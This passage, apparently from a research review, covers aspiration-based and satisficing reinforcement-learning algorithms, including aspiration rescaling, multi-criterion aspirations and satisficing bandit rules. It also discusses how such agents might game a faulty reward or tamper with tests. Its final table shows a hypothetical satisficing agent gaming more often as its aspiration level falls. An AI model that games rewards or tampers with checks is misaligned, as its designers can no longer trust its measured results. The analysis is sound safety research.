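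Dumas and Heitzig's alternative, aspiration rescaling, measures where the aspiration lies between the worst and best totals the agent can expect. Before the first step, the agent expects 12.5 if it will choose the 9 and 10 if it will choose the 4, so an aspiration of 11 lies 40% of the way up this range. After an unlucky first step, the agent mixes the two options to average 6, which is 40% of the way from 4 to 9. Its total is then 7 on average after bad luck and 15 after good luck, so the overall average is 11.

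The agent could also aim for the same fraction of the range at every step, but then the designer can't easily predict the total. In one two-step example, an agent that always maximizes gets 20, while an agent that aims halfway up at each step gets 5 rather than 10, half the maximum.

The algorithms gave promising results in experiments on *bandit problems*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and its choices don't affect its next options. The return depended linearly on the chosen fraction. The algorithms were less reliable in small grid worlds, where each move affects what the agent can do next. Rescaling, which is exact in theory, was less stable than subtraction.

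Rescaling needs accurate Q-values. A maximizer only needs to identify the best action, so it can choose correctly even if it underestimates the value of every action by half. With the same error, the aspiration agent would treat its target as out of reach and choose the most rewarding actions. This happened early in training, when the estimates were too low. With subtraction, an agent that overshoots can sometimes recover by collecting less reward later.

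Dumas and Heitzig got better results by learning the upper and lower limits separately. With a million training steps instead of 100,000, rescaling did as well as subtraction on the bandit problem and in a boat-racing game. Rescaling still did badly on an empty grid where the agent only had to reach an exit. They suspect that the low-reward learner mostly stayed in one corner while the high-reward learner headed for the exit, so neither learned much about the places the other visited.

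These experiments, which came out of a two-month internship, measured how close the agent's return came to its aspiration, but not whether the agent earned that return in the way the designer wanted.

### Several criteria at once

A single score can't express everything a designer means by "enough". Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, let the designer specify a set of acceptable results on several measures. For example, an agent might have to buy a total of ten apples and oranges, in any combination, for no more than €1 each.

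The agent knows how its environment works, including the probability of every outcome, and can never return to a situation it has left. It first finds a few reference policies whose average results surround an acceptable point. At each step, it shifts the acceptable set, shrinking it if necessary, until it fits within what a given action can achieve. It then mixes actions so that the average result stays acceptable.

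Suppose the agent should get between 4 and 6 on average on a single measure over the rest of the task. The action it would prefer on other grounds can bring only between 7 and 9. If it takes that action half the time and one that brings between 1 and 3 the other half, its average falls in the acceptable range. The algorithm makes the preferred action as likely as it can while keeping the average in that range.

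This leaves room for safety rules. The agent could favour actions close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these safety measures, since that could also have unintended consequences. They suggest choosing actions at random, giving safer actions a higher probability.

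If the designer asks for an expected total of at least some amount, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But the set of acceptable totals may shrink along the way, so that it no longer includes the highest total available. The agent then avoids maximizing in situations where a satisficer might not. The algorithm doesn't include quantilization as a special case, although with one measure a different way of passing on the aspiration would produce it.

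The algorithm guarantees acceptable results only on average. An agent that should get 5 might get 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, and one of those results might come from gaming. The designer can limit gaming by measuring it separately, for instance by requiring the agent to succeed in at least 60% of attempts and tamper with the tests in at most 1%. This works for the kinds of gaming the designer has thought of and can detect. In numerical experiments, Dima and colleagues tested how quickly the algorithm finds its reference policies, but they did not test the agent on gaming.

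### Bandit rules with a satisfaction level

Other researchers have built satisfaction levels into algorithms for bandit problems. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026), Thomas Michel and Ronald Ortner's SAT-UCB chooses among the options whose average reward so far has reached a satisfaction level $S$. If none has, it explores by a standard rule that favours options with a good record or few trials. Michel and Ortner judge such an algorithm by how far its rewards fall short of $S$, and give no credit for exceeding it.

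Shinriki and colleagues study a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing. If the agent has tried option $i$ in a share $\rho_i$ of all trials and received $\bar r_i$ on average, it picks the option with the highest value of

$$I_i = \rho_i(\bar r_i - S).$$

Suppose one option has averaged 0.5 over 80 trials and another 0.4 over 20. With an aspiration level of $S = 0.45$, their values are 0.04 and −0.01, so the agent stays with the familiar option. With $S = 0.6$, they are −0.08 and −0.04, so the agent tries the less familiar one. The agent therefore stays with a familiar option that is good enough and explores when no option is. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent uses the same score, apart from a factor common to all the options.

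If $S$ is higher than every option's true average, the agent never settles on one. Shinriki and colleagues compared the rules' total regret on 1,000 simulated bandit problems, each with eight options whose success rates were random. With $S$ halfway between the two best options, risk-sensitive satisficing had less regret than SAT-UCB+, an improved version of Michel and Ortner's rule. With $S$ at 1, the highest possible reward, the regret of risk-sensitive satisficing kept growing in proportion to time.

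They then let the agent lower $S$ as it gathered evidence. Suppose the best-looking option has averaged 0.9 and the only alternative 0.6. If the agent has tried the alternative 5 times, their formula lowers $S$ from 1 to about 0.98, and after 10 tries to about 0.91. With this adjustment, regret was lower than with SAT-UCB+ even when $S$ started at 1. Earlier work had proved that regret stays finite if $S$ is fixed between the two best options, but that proof doesn't cover an $S$ that changes.

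These simulations used only genuine rewards, so they can't show how the rule would handle gaming. Among these studies, only Carey's experiments tested a design with a faulty reward. The four actions above suggest what a similar test of risk-sensitive satisficing would find.

| Satisfaction level | Actions that meet it | What the agent does in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | hard work, gaming | settles on one of them, depending on early results |
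| 0.925, halfway between the best two | gaming | games |
| 1, fixed | none | games 59% of the time, works hard 30% |
| 1, adjusted | none at first | games more and more as the level falls towards 0.95 |

With an aspiration level of 0.8, the agent may settle permanently on honest work, like a satisficer that finds honest work first. But only the highest-scoring action meets the level that Shinriki and colleagues call optimal, and here that action is gaming. Lowering the level from 1 reduces regret on the measured score by making the agent game more often.
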